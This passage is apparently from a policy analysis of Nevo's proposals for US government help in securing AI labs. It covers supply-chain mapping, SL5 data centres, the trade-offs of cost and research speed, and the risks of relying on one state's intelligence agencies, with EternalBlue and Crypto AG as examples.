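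Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency help labs audit their software and its dependencies, and that the defence research agency DARPA develop tools for replacing insecure code and proving software correct. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to individual components, including open-source software and shipping routes. It would look for parts with only one source and list the alternatives. A lab could map its own suppliers, but it can't see whether its competitors depend on the same small firm.

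The mapping looks like good value even if the government does nothing else, because it would show where to spend money on audits and reviewers. It would also be very useful to a hostile state that stole it.

### Cost, speed and dependence on one state

Nevo's most expensive proposal is a set of government-owned data centres that meet SL5, built with private partners for tens of billions of dollars. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. The full cost is large for a public programme but less so for the industry, since Anthropic alone has committed at least $276 billion to three cloud providers. Taxpayers could reasonably ask the labs to pay a good part of it.

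The labs worry more about the effect on speed. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly slow research or make it harder for staff to work together. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and letting the country decide later whether to use them. The group behind the SL5 draft similarly wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparing early and switching later makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to prepare. It works less well against supply-chain attacks, because a state that compromised a supplier before the switch may still have access afterwards.

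Relying on one government creates a different risk. Intelligence agencies look for flaws to exploit as well as to fix, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to keep secret. According to reports that RAND cites, the NSA knew about a Windows flaw and its exploit, EternalBlue, for years before they became public. After EternalBlue leaked, attackers used it in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

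States have also used suppliers to spy on their customers. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and used it to sell weakened cipher machines to other governments. A French lab such as Mistral would therefore have some reason to hesitate before installing a driver that only the NSA had approved. An official list of trusted suppliers could also push all the labs towards the same few products, creating a monoculture.

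These objections are weaker when outsiders can check the results of the help. A French company can verify a machine-checked proof, read a published fix, or rebuild an open-source program and compare the hashes without trusting the US government. But it would have to trust the results of a secret inspection of NVIDIA's firmware, unless its own government's inspectors could take part.
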